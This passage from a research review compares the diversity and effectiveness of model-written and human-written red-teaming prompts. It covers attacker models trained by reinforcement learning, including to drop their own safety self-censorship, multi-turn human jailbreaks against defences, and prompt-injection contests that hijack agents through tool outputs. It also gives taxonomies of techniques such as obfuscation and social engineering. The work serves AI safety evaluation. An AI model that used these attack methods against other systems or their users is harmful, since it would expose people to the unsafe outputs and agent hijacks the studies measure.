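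The success rates were measured against the original, untrained version of the target, so they reflect the attacker's progress and not changes in the target. Near-duplicates here are attacks on the same request with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Most attacks were still below that threshold at the end of training, so a developer who only removed near-duplicates would have missed much of the narrowing.

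The attackers did not narrow steadily. In Run 1, diversity retention rose to 1.41 after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In Run 2 it reached 1.66 after the second update, while in Run 3 it started near 1 and then fell. Run 1 was still at 1.08 at the check after round 4, so a developer who stopped there would have concluded that training made the attacks slightly more diverse. The soup calculation may explain the early rise, since it shows that a new technique adds variety until it is used as often as the old one, then reduces variety as it replaces the old one.

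Changes in the mix of techniques fit this explanation. Tava sorted the successful attacks into seven families by matching their embeddings to short descriptions. Across the three runs, hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Format transformation, which asks for the content as a translation, a list or some other form, fell from 53% to 16%.

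The share of successes that used hypothetical framing varied widely between runs. Run 1 had the most successes and the highest share, which raised the combined figure. At the last update of Run 3, hypothetical framing made up only 32% of successes, and contextual manipulation, which builds a harmless-looking backstory around the request, made up 30%. Yet Run 3 lost as much diversity, measured by embedding distance, as the other runs. The attacks within each family may have become more alike, or the labels, which no person checked, may be too crude to show the change.

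Some of the measured loss of diversity comes from longer attacks. The average attack roughly doubled in length in Runs 1 and 3, and the embeddings of longer attacks were closer together even before training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, diversity retention was 0.68 to 0.72. The confidence intervals all stay below 1 but extend above 0.75, so a loss of diversity is well supported for these runs, but a loss of more than a quarter is less certain after controlling for length.

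Tava stopped training early, partly because of budget, after seeing that all three runs had fallen below the threshold at update 22. This may exaggerate the effect, because the values fluctuated enough for the timing to matter. For example, Run 1 recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 between updates 16 and 18 before falling again. Planned tests on other requests never took place. AdvBench is so repetitive that some of the 26 requests probably duplicate each other, which would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

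The experiment also had no comparison run, such as one with a fixed target or a different reward. It shows that diversity fell during training but can't show whether the reward for success, the changing target or some detail of the training method caused this.

The two Microsoft studies are more convincing together. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their attacker a strategy and rewarded it for following that strategy, which could have caused the narrowing by itself. Tava did neither, and fictional and hypothetical attacks still became much more common. Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the target fixed in their diversity comparison, so an attacker can end up with a narrow set of framings even when the target doesn't change. But both studies used Qwen2.5-14B attackers and AdvBench requests. Other attackers might settle on something other than fiction, or narrow less.

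### When the attacker refuses

A safety-trained attacker model may refuse to write a harmful prompt, or write one too mild to be useful. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoRed* by changing only the generator in their attack system. The system gives the generator a persona and asks it for a one-line question that would indirectly draw out harmful information. A second model then predicts how many of six small target models would give an unsafe reply, and a prompt counts as usable if the prediction is at least five.

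| Generator | Usable prompts from a 50,000-prompt run |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 4,512 |
| Mistral-Large | 1,944 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0 |

The Llama model produced no usable prompts in 50,000 attempts, so its true rate is almost certainly below 0.01%, and a larger sample would hardly help. Diao and colleagues say the likely reason is its stronger safety training. They don't report how many of its outputs were outright refusals and how many were harmless questions. The scoring model was also right only 68% of the time when it predicted that more than half of the targets would fail.

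Unlike the other two causes, refusal could remove whole harm types from a set. Suppose the restaurant's policy lists ten forbidden behaviours, and the attacker model refuses to write about three of them, including poisoning a diner. If the developer asks for 100 prompts on each behaviour, the set will contain 700 prompts and cover 70% of the policy. If the developer instead generates prompts until there are 1,000, they will all be about the other seven behaviours, and the developer won't be able to detect the gap from the size of the set. Counting refusals separately for each harm type would reveal it.

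*AutoRed* does not directly show this pattern, because it does not divide its counts by harm type. Refusals are probably spread unevenly, since developers train models to be stricter about some harms than others. Diao and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because their system depends on generators with weak safety training, which may become harder to find.

Refusals do not explain why the attacks in Tava's experiment became less varied. The instructions described the task as an authorised safety evaluation, and after training began, no more than 2.9% of the attacks in any test batch were invalid, a category that includes refusals.

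Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, can be especially likely to hold back when asked to write attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that these models often recognised the task as adversarial and censored themselves. Before training, a Qwen reasoning model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on none of the AdvBench test requests and 0.5% of the HarmBench ones. The researchers then trained it with a method that included a reward for reasoning that kept to the attack. The model stopped censoring itself after about ten training steps, and its success rates eventually rose to 79% on AdvBench and 71% on HarmBench.

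Removing a model's refusals is not enough to make it a good attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen2.5-14B with its safety training removed. With one message per attack, it succeeded on 22.5% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 23.3% for the ordinary model and 79.1% for the one they had trained to attack. An uncensored GPT-4o succeeded on 2.5%. A developer who switches to an uncensored generator to cover the missing harm types may therefore get prompts too weak to show whether the target is safe.

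## How diverse are model-written sets beside human-written ones?

People also repeat themselves, so it is hard to judge how narrow an attacker model's prompts are without comparing them with human-written ones. The results differ by technique, topic, style and harm type, and they depend heavily on who wrote the human set.

### An early comparison with crowdworkers

Perez and colleagues directly compared model-written questions with human-written ones when they introduced red teaming with language models. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and their main attacker was also Gopher. The simplest version of the attacker wrote half a million questions by continuing a list of questions to ask someone. Three other versions were meant to be harder on the target. One saw examples of earlier questions, mostly successful ones, another was fine-tuned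 on successful questions, and the third was trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The human questions came from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), a dataset in which paid crowdworkers tried to provoke chatbots into offensive replies. BAD contains 2,598 questions that open a conversation, so the researchers took the same number from each generator.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU | Distinct-3 |
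|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (BAD) | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 | 69.1% |
| Large attacker, plain prompting | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Large attacker, with examples | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Large attacker, fine-tuned | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Large attacker, strongest penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Large attacker, weakest penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
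| Small attacker, with examples | 13.4% | 36.1% | 33.7 | 79.1% |

No version of the large attacker beat the crowdworkers on both success and diversity. Plain prompting produced slightly more varied questions than the crowdworkers did, but drew less than a third as many offensive replies. Reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty came close to the crowdworkers on both measures. With the weakest penalty, the attacker succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

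The crowdworkers' questions were also more often offensive in themselves, at about 36% compared with 2.3% to 19.5% for the large attacker. Perez and colleagues took this as a sign that people and models concentrate on different failures.

The last row of the table, from an attacker with only 7 billion parameters, weakens both conclusions. This attacker's examples were almost always the most successful earlier questions. Its questions drew more offensive replies than the crowdworkers' did, were more varied on all four of the study's diversity measures, and were just as rude. The difference in rudeness therefore had more to do with the examples an attacker was given than with whether a person or a model wrote the questions.

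The comparison was not entirely fair to the crowdworkers, because they had written their questions for other chatbots, as the start of longer conversations. The result may also not carry over to current attackers, because Gopher was trained only to predict text. An attacker also trained on preferences might write less varied questions.

All four measures count words, so we can learn little from them about topics. Many of the plainly prompted questions were about work, school, family, romance and hobbies, as one would expect from a list of questions to ask someone. Even so, of the 100 noun phrases in generated questions that most often led to offensive replies, 35 never appeared in the crowdworkers' messages. Some of that difference probably comes from the size of the generated set, since half a million questions can mention many things.

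### Attack techniques

*WildTeaming at Scale* counts the jailbreak tactics in prompts from several kinds of sources. Its main source was two large logs of conversations between chatbots and ordinary users, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The researchers took conversations that a moderation filter had flagged and kept the prompts that got a harmful reply from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these prompts and listed 35 tactics. They then used GPT-4 to find those tactics and new ones in the whole collection, and a program to cluster tactics with similar definitions.

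The 16,854 user prompts had 5,688 clusters. 400 prompts written by PAIR, the automated method that revises a request by trial and error, had 162. A sample of 500 prompts from HH-RLHF, which contains attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers, had 66.

The users' prompts form 35 times as many clusters as PAIR's, but there are also 42 times as many prompts. PAIR has 0.41 clusters per prompt and the users have 0.34, but this ratio favours the smaller set because added prompts can repeat clusters that are already there. For example, the LMSYS prompts contain 2,526 clusters on their own, but adding them to the WildChat prompts raised the total by only 1,785.

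Rarefaction would solve this, but it requires the number of prompts in each cluster, and the study's table gives only totals. The totals do set a minimum. If a cluster appears in at least one of n prompts, a random sample of k prompts has at least a k/n chance of including it, so

expected clusters in k prompts ≥ (k / n) × clusters in n prompts

The last column of this table applies the formula to samples of 400 prompts, treating the clusters as fixed.

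| Source | Prompts | Tactics per prompt | Clusters | Expected clusters in 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat users | 8,981 | 6.93 | 3,903 | at least 174 |
| LMSYS users | 7,873 | 5.49 | 2,526 | at least 128 |
| DAN, a collection of jailbreak templates | 666 | 6.57 | 510 | at least 306 |
| PAIR | 400 | 4.64 | 162 | 162 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 500 | 1.77 | 66 | 53 to 66 |

At equal size, the WildChat users and the DAN templates still have more clusters of tactics than PAIR. The minimum cluster count for the WildChat users is probably far too low, because it was calculated as if no cluster appeared in more than one prompt, and the average cluster contains 16 tactics. For the LMSYS users, the totals don't show whether they would have more clusters than PAIR at equal size. Two other automated methods had fewer clusters than PAIR, with 149 and 118 from 398 prompts each.

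The crowdworkers' attacks fell into far fewer clusters than those from any of the three automated methods, even though the sample included more crowdworker prompts. A developer who compared models with the crowdworkers would conclude that models use more varied techniques than people, but one who compared them with the WildChat prompts would conclude the opposite.

These groups of people were doing different things. The crowdworkers used fewer than two tactics per prompt, perhaps because direct requests often worked on the assistants they were attacking. The user prompts are successes selected from enormous logs, so they show what many people managed collectively, not what a typical user writes. The automated methods are also old, since PAIR dates from 2023.

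A fairer test would give people and a model the same task, as Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues did in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), although their target was a classifier rather than a chatbot. The classifier labelled short accounts of personal experiences as true or invented. People and Llama 3.3 received the same instructions to rewrite a true account so that it seemed invented, or the reverse, without changing its meaning. Each attacker had up to ten attempts at an account and got the classifier's verdict after each one. The analysis covered 223 human attacks, each by a different person, and 278 by the model.

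The model generally changed the text more than people did, but in the same way whatever the goal. The researchers measured 30 features, including the use of words about thinking, which theories of lying associate with invented accounts.

| Average change in score | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking words, invented account made to seem true | −0.91 | −1.36 |
| Thinking words, true account made to seem invented | +1.93 | −2.32 |
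| Reading grade, invented account made to seem true | +4.03 | +7.13 |
| Reading grade, true account made to seem invented | +1.95 | +8.95 |

People used fewer thinking words to make an account seem true and more to make it seem invented. In both cases, the model used fewer thinking words and its text became much harder to read. As a result, it almost never made a true account seem invented, while people succeeded about half the time.

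Pfründer and colleagues checked whether the model was just paraphrasing. When they asked it to reword accounts without mentioning deception, it was less effective at making invented accounts seem true, so it had been attempting the task. It apparently had a single approach, which suited only one of the two goals.

This is good evidence that one model adapted its technique less than people did. It is weaker evidence about diversity, because the researchers compared average changes rather than how much attackers within each group differed. They also removed the 70 human rewrites that strayed furthest from the original meaning, which may have excluded some of the more unusual attempts. In the main comparison, they used only one attacker model and gave it no examples.

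Both studies suggest that models left to choose their own techniques use a narrower range than skilled or numerous human attackers. This was not true of the crowdworkers, so it does not hold for every group of people. It may also not hold for a model given a catalogue of techniques, since AutoPI's attacker succeeded with most of those in its taxonomy.

### Topics and places

Model-written sets cover topics better than human-written ones. Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest, collected 6,105 prompts that look harmless but make image generators produce unsafe pictures. Removing duplicates left only 3,748, and sexual prompts outnumbered hateful ones eight to one. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) therefore took 250 prompts from each of four categories (bias, hate, sexual content and violence), drawing on as many contributors as possible.

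They gave these 1,000 human prompts as seeds to four language models, along with seven attack strategies that contestants had used, such as coded language and vague wording. For each seed and strategy, the models wrote 20 variants, and a program kept four that differed from one another. After some refusals, this hybrid method, called Seed2Harvest, produced 27,650 prompts. The researchers also made one set from the seeds alone and another from the strategies alone. They then used a program to find the place names in each set.

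The effective number of places in this table is 2 to the power of the entropy the researchers report. The researchers must have used base-2 logarithms, because 58 places could give an entropy of at most 4.06 with natural logarithms.

| Set | Prompts | Places named | Entropy | Effective number of places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 58 | 5.28 | 39 |
| Models, seeds only | about 1,000 | 186 | 6.34 | 81 |
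| Models, strategies only | 1,050 | 130 | 5.99 | 64 |
| Models, seeds and strategies | 27,650 | 535 | 7.48 | 179 |

Both model-written sets are about the same size as the human-written set, but each mentions more than twice as many places. The hybrid set mentions the most, but it has nearly 28 times as many prompts as the human-written set, and the published figures don't show how many places a random 1,000 of them would mention. Its effective number of places is only 4.6 times that of the human-written set.

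Some of the variety comes from the instructions. One of the seven strategies is to substitute different places, and another is to vary the group of people in the prompt. The seeds-only set is more informative because its models had no such strategies, yet they still named three times as many places as human writers did.

Place names are only a small part of what a prompt is about. One contestant's prompt was "Friday Prayers", and the image generator produced pictures of only Muslims. That prompt names no place, so it adds nothing to the count, but writing it relied on knowing that other faiths also hold services on Fridays. Someone could add a different city to each of a hundred prompts without finding another example like it. Quaye and colleagues warn that some generated prompts may depend on stereotypes of the places they mention.

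Model-written sets of ordinary questions show a similar combination of breadth and gaps. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares 1,851 model-written questions for a university's question-answering system with 322 questions from real students. The model's questions drew on 165 information sources and the students' on 53. Class schedules accounted for 27% of the students' questions and 8.3% of the model's. The academic calendar accounted for 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the model's. The topics still differed when the paper compared equal numbers of questions.

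A red-teaming set could have the same problem. If most attackers of the restaurant's assistant want the soup recipe or a free meal, a set spread evenly over 50 topics is more varied than the real attacks but poorly predicts how often the assistant will fail. The set may also leave out a topic that customers raise every day.

### Language and local knowledge

The people who write a human set also limit its topics. None of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. Two recent benchmarks show what people from other places can add.

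For *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), data collectors in Nigeria wrote 343 harmful prompts in English. The researchers did not show them JailbreakBench, a standard English benchmark, so that they would not copy its style. The new prompts cover local government, regional conflicts and other subjects that JailbreakBench leaves out. One, for example, is about forging results from a particular West African examining board, rather than cheating in exams generally. Native speakers then adapted the prompts for seven African languages.

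JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful prompts, so any set of 343 would probably contain something new. Akinode and colleagues also removed the writers' prompts that GPT-5.2 refused easily. To translate prompts into Yoruba, the team used a small open model and had people correct its output, because Google Translate handled Yoruba accents poorly and commercial language models often refused to translate the harmful prompts. A developer who relies on a commercial model to translate red-teaming prompts could therefore lose some of them.

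For *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers in seven Southeast Asian countries to choose topics that mattered locally and write safe and unsafe prompts about them. The speakers chose 1,338 topics, including taboos, beliefs and tensions between communities. The researchers plotted the embeddings of these prompts beside those of 600 prompts from three general English benchmarks. Even when all the prompts were in English, the local ones formed visibly separate clusters. This suggests that the subject matter differs, but it doesn't show by how much, because such plots can exaggerate the gaps between clusters.

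Personal experience can also supply topics and techniques. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 South Koreans who had faced prejudice for attending universities outside Seoul. The participants drew on that experience to work out how to make a chatbot reveal the same bias. Outsiders can easily miss this prejudice because university rank looks like a fair measure of ability.

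None of these three studies had a model write prompts to the same brief as the human writers. They show that general English benchmarks lack many local topics and that local people can supply them. The studies leave open whether a model could also supply them if a developer asked it about Nigerian exams or Korean universities, though the developer would first have to know that those subjects mattered.

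### Style

Quaye and colleagues argue for combining human and machine work partly because synthetic prompts have a "mechanistic style", meaning they look less like the prompts people write in practice. Their main results don't test this difference in style. They counted places and groups, and used three image classifiers to check how often the prompts produced unsafe pictures. A set of prompts that were identical except for the city they named would score very well on the count of places.

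Studies outside red teaming also support the claim. For example, *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compared about 800 human essays with about 800 model-written ones on the same topics, using one embedding model that represents meaning and another that represents writing style.

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance, meaning | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Vendi Score, meaning | 89.0 | 83.8 |
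| Mean distance, style | 0.348 | 0.089 |
| Vendi Score, style | 3.3 | 1.57 |

The two sets were almost equally varied in meaning, but the human essays were about four times as far apart in style. The rows use different embedding models, so only comparisons within a row are valid. A developer using an ordinary embedding model would have seen almost no difference between the sets.

A much smaller study, *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* (2025), asked people and models to write instructions for judging whether a document is relevant to a search. The 12 human prompts varied more in wording than the 12 model-written ones. With so few prompts, one unusual writer could make a large difference.

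Instructions can change a model's style, but a model that matches people on one feature may not match them on others. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compares three model-written sets of 1,000 queries with 1,000 real queries to a question-answering system. GPT-5.2 wrote one set, and GPT-3.5 wrote the other two, one as keywords and one as natural questions.

| | Real users | GPT-5.2 | Keywords | Questions |
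|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 7.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| Single-word queries | 8.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Queries of 16 words or more | 6.6% | 67.7% | 0.5% | 39.4% |
| Keyword style | 40.4% | 39.7% | 94.8% | 4.8% |

The keyword set has nearly the same average length as the real queries, but it contains hardly any single words or long messages. The GPT-5.2 set has almost the same share of keyword-style queries as the real set, but its queries are three times as long on average. Real users wrote in a mix of styles that none of the three sets reproduced. The students' questions in *Beyond Benchmark Scores* were also shorter than the generated ones, averaging 6.8 words against 15.7.

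This suggests that a developer who asks an attacker model for messages to the restaurant's assistant will probably get too many complete, well-formed sentences. Asking for short and careless messages would fix the average but might produce a set where every message is like that. In these studies, model-written text is consistently narrower in style, but how much narrower red-teaming prompts are is still uncertain. The model's questions in the 2022 comparison were about as varied in wording as the crowdworkers', though word counts can miss differences in style.

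### Harm types

By default, both people and models write prompts that cover harm types unevenly. The Nibbler contestants wrote far more sexual prompts than hateful ones, and the attacker models that Yun and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning converged on a few hazard categories.

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) describes a test set in which a picture and a question are each harmless but become risky together. People wrote 167 of the items. For another 102, a model drafted a question from a picture, and human reviewers then edited or rejected the draft.

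| Harm type | Written by people | Drafted by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 19 | 10 |
| Dangerous behaviour | 18 | 22 |
| Morality | 20 | 18 |
| Crime | 18 | 24 |
| Politics | 16 | 6 |
| Discrimination | 18 | 3 |
| Religion | 20 | 4 |
| Misread information | 17 | 5 |
| Privacy | 21 | 10 |

The human-written items are spread almost evenly across the nine harm types. Their effective number of harm types is 9.0, compared with 7.2 for the model-drafted items. Danger, morality and crime make up 63% of the model-drafted items but 34% of the human-written ones, while discrimination, religion and politics are much rarer among the model-drafted items.

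The human writers and the model probably worked under different rules, which could explain some of the humans' apparent advantage. The human writers seem to have aimed for balance, since their counts fall between 16 and 21 in every category. The model chose whichever harm suited the picture from a list in its instructions, and that list didn't include misread information. The pictures and the reviewers' decisions could also have affected the totals.

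A model can cover many kinds of harm when it works from a list of them. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, gave their system 314 risk categories and report that its test cases were as diverse as those in human-curated benchmarks. The breadth came largely from the list, since the system breaks each category into scenarios before writing any prompts. The well-balanced LatentGuardCoPro image prompts also started from a list.

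Balance across harm types therefore seems to depend more on whether someone planned for it than on who wrote the prompts. A balanced set can still leave out subjects within those types. All 343 of the Nigerian writers' prompts fit into JailbreakBench's ten existing categories, so counting harm types would not have shown that the English benchmark lacked their subjects.

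## Do model-written sets miss failures that people find?

Model-written prompts are often narrower than human ones in style and local subject matter, but a narrow set could still expose every failure that a varied one does. To test this, researchers would have to have people and attacker models pursue the same goals against the same targets, with comparable effort and the same judge, then count the failures found only by people, only by models, and by both.

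Success rates alone do not supply these counts. Suppose people get the restaurant's assistant to break seven of its ten rules, and an attacker model gets it to break six. If all six are among the seven, the model found nothing that people missed. If only three are, it found three failures that people missed. In general, if people achieve H of N goals and models achieve A, the number B that both achieve has limits:

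max(0, H + A − N) ≤ B ≤ min(H, A)

If people achieve H goals, models achieve A, and B of those goals are achieved by both, then only people achieve H − B goals and only models achieve A − B. Published totals therefore at least set a range for each count.

The overlap between the failures people find and those models find also gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists estimate an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If people find 70 separate failures, models find 60, and 42 are the same, the estimated total is 70 × 60 / 42 = 100. Together they found 88, so about 12 remain. The true number remaining is probably higher, because the formula assumes independent searches, and both people and models tend to find the easy failures first.

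Researchers also have to decide when two attacks expose the same failure, for example by asking whether one fix would stop both. Equal effort is hard to define too. *The Attacker Moves Second* points out that automated attacks may make orders of magnitude more attempts than people and still finish sooner. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that red teaming also has no standard definition of success.

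### People in longer conversations

The best-known evidence for a human advantage comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), in which Li, Han and colleagues tested four defences, each built into an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Experienced red-teamers chatted with the defended models and tried to get harmful answers to 240 HarmBench requests. Up to three people could try each request independently, with up to 30 minutes each.

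The researchers also ran six automated attacks on three of the defences, and each attack had to succeed with a single message. GPT-4o and human reviewers checked the successful human and automated attacks, but in a different order for each. The fourth defence, CYGNET, was closed, so its automated results come from its developers' tests.

In this table, the last two columns apply the limits above to the published totals.

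| Defence | People | Best automated attack | All automated attacks combined | Requests only people broke | Requests only automated attacks broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 104–124 | 0–20 |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 157–181 | 0–24 |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% | 47–76 | 0–29 |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

People succeeded more than 70% of the time against the LAT and CYGNET defences, while every automated attack stayed below 10%. On all three defences that the researchers tested with both human and automated attacks, the automated attacks failed on dozens of requests where people succeeded, and on LAT they failed on at least 157.

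This was a large gap, but the red-teamers could hold a conversation, an advantage that doesn't depend on being human. About 92% of their successful attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn. They broke 685 of the 960 combinations of request and defence, but only about 6% of the 960 with a single message. That is close to the best automated attack's result on RR and LAT, and far below its result on DERTA. The red-teamers might have done better with single messages if they had been limited to one, since they were free to continue the conversation. Still, the study provides no evidence that single messages written by people find more failures than single messages written by models.

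Separating the effect of using human attackers from the effect of allowing a conversation would require testing people limited to one message and an automated attacker that can converse. Crescendo, an attacker of the second kind, had already been described, but its code was not available when Li and colleagues ran their tests. The human tactic most like Crescendo, a series of harmless-looking steps towards a harmful request, worked against all four defences. Direct requests, which require little human ingenuity, also worked against all four. Li and colleagues warn against treating their results as a one-to-one comparison, partly because human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automated testing.

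A later automated attacker closed the gap on RR, also known as Circuit Breakers. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes an attacker model, trained with reinforcement learning, that succeeded against this defence on 100% of the HarmBench requests used. The attacker submitted one text at a time and had five rounds to improve it. If the requests were the same as in the 2024 study, the attacker succeeded on every request that people did.

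The attacker had help that the red-teamers lacked, including a description of the defence and a score based partly on the target's word probabilities. But its success means breaking RR did not require a human writer or a long conversation. The 2024 gap on RR therefore reflects how weak the automated attacks of the time were. The same may be true of LAT and CYGNET, but this experiment did not include them.

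### A crowd against an automated search

*The Attacker Moves Second* also contains the comparison closest to the standard. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes by trying to hijack simulated AI agents with text planted in the output of the agents' tools. The researchers also ran an automated search on 29 scenarios from the competition, each a combination of task, target model and defence. In this search, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attacks based on how the target had responded, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's task, and human judges settled contestants' appeals.

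At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, or 20. Because people broke all 29, these totals fix all three counts:

| Found by | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Both | 20 |
| Only people | 9 |
| Only the automated search | 0 |

The search could not have scored above zero in the last row, because people had already found everything it could have found. A harder set of scenarios would have better tested whether the search finds failures that people miss.

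The effort was also very unequal, since up to about 500 people tried each scenario while the search ran once. If each run had a 20% chance of success in the nine scenarios the search missed, ten independent runs would break about eight of them. The researchers expect repeated runs to help a lot because results varied widely between runs.

Most individual human attempts failed too. Only 0.2% to 0.3% of human submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini when it used a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, one broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search.

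The crowd's size therefore explains much of its perfect record. Skill also contributed, since people collectively needed fewer queries than the search to reach the same success rate. A fairer comparison would match the crowd against many runs by several different attacker models, because one run by one model is closer to a single contestant.

### When automation did better

Mulla and colleagues compared automated and manual attacks on the Crucible platform, where users try to solve challenges such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. Users who automated at least some of their attempts eventually solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. The automated group had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges.

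Automation here means that a program sent the messages. A language model may have written them, or a person may have supplied a template or a list of variations. More than half of the cases in the automated group also included manual sessions, which may account for some of that group's successes. The study is therefore mainly about the value of making many attempts.

Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8.0. If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, a session with eight attempts would succeed at least once about 8% of the time and one with 472 about 99% of the time, even if the messages were equally good. The method of sorting sessions strengthened the link between automation and the number of attempts, because its first step labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. Users also chose whether to automate,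 and those who could write a script may have been more skilled to begin with.

By a rough count from the published results, 27 challenges have both automated and manual solutions. Two others, deeptweak and popcorn, have only automated solutions, and one, squeeze3, has only manual ones. These exceptions are weak evidence, because only about four people tried popcorn entirely by hand and about two automated their attempts at squeeze3. The paper's text also gives a manual solving time for popcorn, which contradicts its table.

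Automated attacks can succeed through persistence. In one automated session on popcorn, a challenge to make a chatbot reveal the contents of a protected database table, 613 attempts failed before a message that slightly misspelled the table's name worked. The chatbot revealed the contents even as it replied that it could not permit the request. Mulla and colleagues think a person would have given up on this approach after a few dozen attempts.

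In one reported case, a person got a secret on the twelfth attempt by turning the request into a guessing game. The attack shows how quickly a person can hit on a good idea, but it did not reveal a weakness that only people could find, since everyone who used automation on the same challenge solved it.

### GPT-Red and human competitors

By July 2026, a general-purpose model with no special training as an attacker could match human competitors on at least one set of tasks. OpenAI took scenarios from the prompt-injection competition of Dziemian and colleagues, removed the human-written attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 succeeded about as often as people had when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and considerably more often when it could try out attacks on the target. GPT-Red, which was trained as an attacker, had by far the highest success rate.

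This comparison used the same scenarios, but effort was again unequal. GPT-Red could query the target repeatedly, and its training took about as much computing power as the final reinforcement learning stage of a GPT-5 model. The reported result is also an average success rate, and attackers with equal averages may break different scenarios. GPT-5.5 and people could therefore have tied without finding the same failures.

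OpenAI cautions that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in every respect, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. This is plausible because someone else chooses GPT-Red's goal and where its attack will appear, and in training it could usually change only one tool response or a few files. It has also had less training on images, multi-turn attacks, and getting models to produce forbidden content. A person testing the restaurant's assistant might notice that it reads customer reviews and that anyone can post one, a route that an attacker model limited to writing chat messages would never test.

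Another reason to hold human competitions, according to NIST, the US standards agency, is that they better indicate how well defences will withstand real attackers. That could be true even if models find more failures in total, as long as real attackers behave more like contestants than like GPT-Red.

Old human attacks can also miss failures in a newer model. When OpenAI replayed the competitors' attacks on GPT-5.6, none genuinely succeeded. GPT-Red, writing new attacks in the same kind of scenario, still succeeded, though less than 4% of the time. The rate was low partly because GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks. But a developer who relied on the replay alone could have concluded that nothing was left to fix. The comparison is weak evidence of what people could do now, since the competitors never had a chance to adapt to GPT-5.6.

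### Techniques that benchmarks leave out

People who attack a working defence use a different mix of techniques from the mix in common benchmarks. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), which introduced PIAtlas, compared 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks with a random sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject. In that public contest, people tried to hijack an email assistant protected by several defences. The paper's taxonomy has six classes, and one attack can belong to several.

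| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmark templates | Contest templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text appears to come from | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How readable the text is to a filter | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason given for complying | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The role or situation | 14% | 4% |
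| Output coercion | The form of the reply | 8% | 12% |

The agent benchmarks that researchers often use to test defences are narrower still. If a class counts as covered only when at least 5% of a benchmark's templates use it, ASB and InjecAgent cover two classes, and AgentDojo and AgentDyn cover four. None of them has a template that relies on role-play or an invented situation. A defence could get a perfect score on any of these benchmarks without being tested on a third or more of the classes.

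Some of the difference in the table comes from one benchmark, ASB. It supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates, and those 2,000 consist of 400 tool names in a few standard wrappers. Without ASB, the share of benchmark templates that use social engineering would rise from 29% to about 52%, closer to the contest's 67%. Obfuscation would rise only to about 9%, and structural spoofing would stay near a third, so ASB explains little of the gap in either class.

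The contest figures show what people tried, whether or not it worked, and only about 2% of the distinct submissions to the competitions in the collection achieved their goal. Many LLMail-Inject templates are also near-duplicates, so a few persistent contestants could have raised the share of a favourite technique. Damianakis and Psounis examined thirteen publicly disclosed attacks on real systems and found obfuscation in only one, or two if a documented variant counts. Thirteen cases are too few to establish how common a technique is, but they are a reason not to assume that real attackers resemble contestants.

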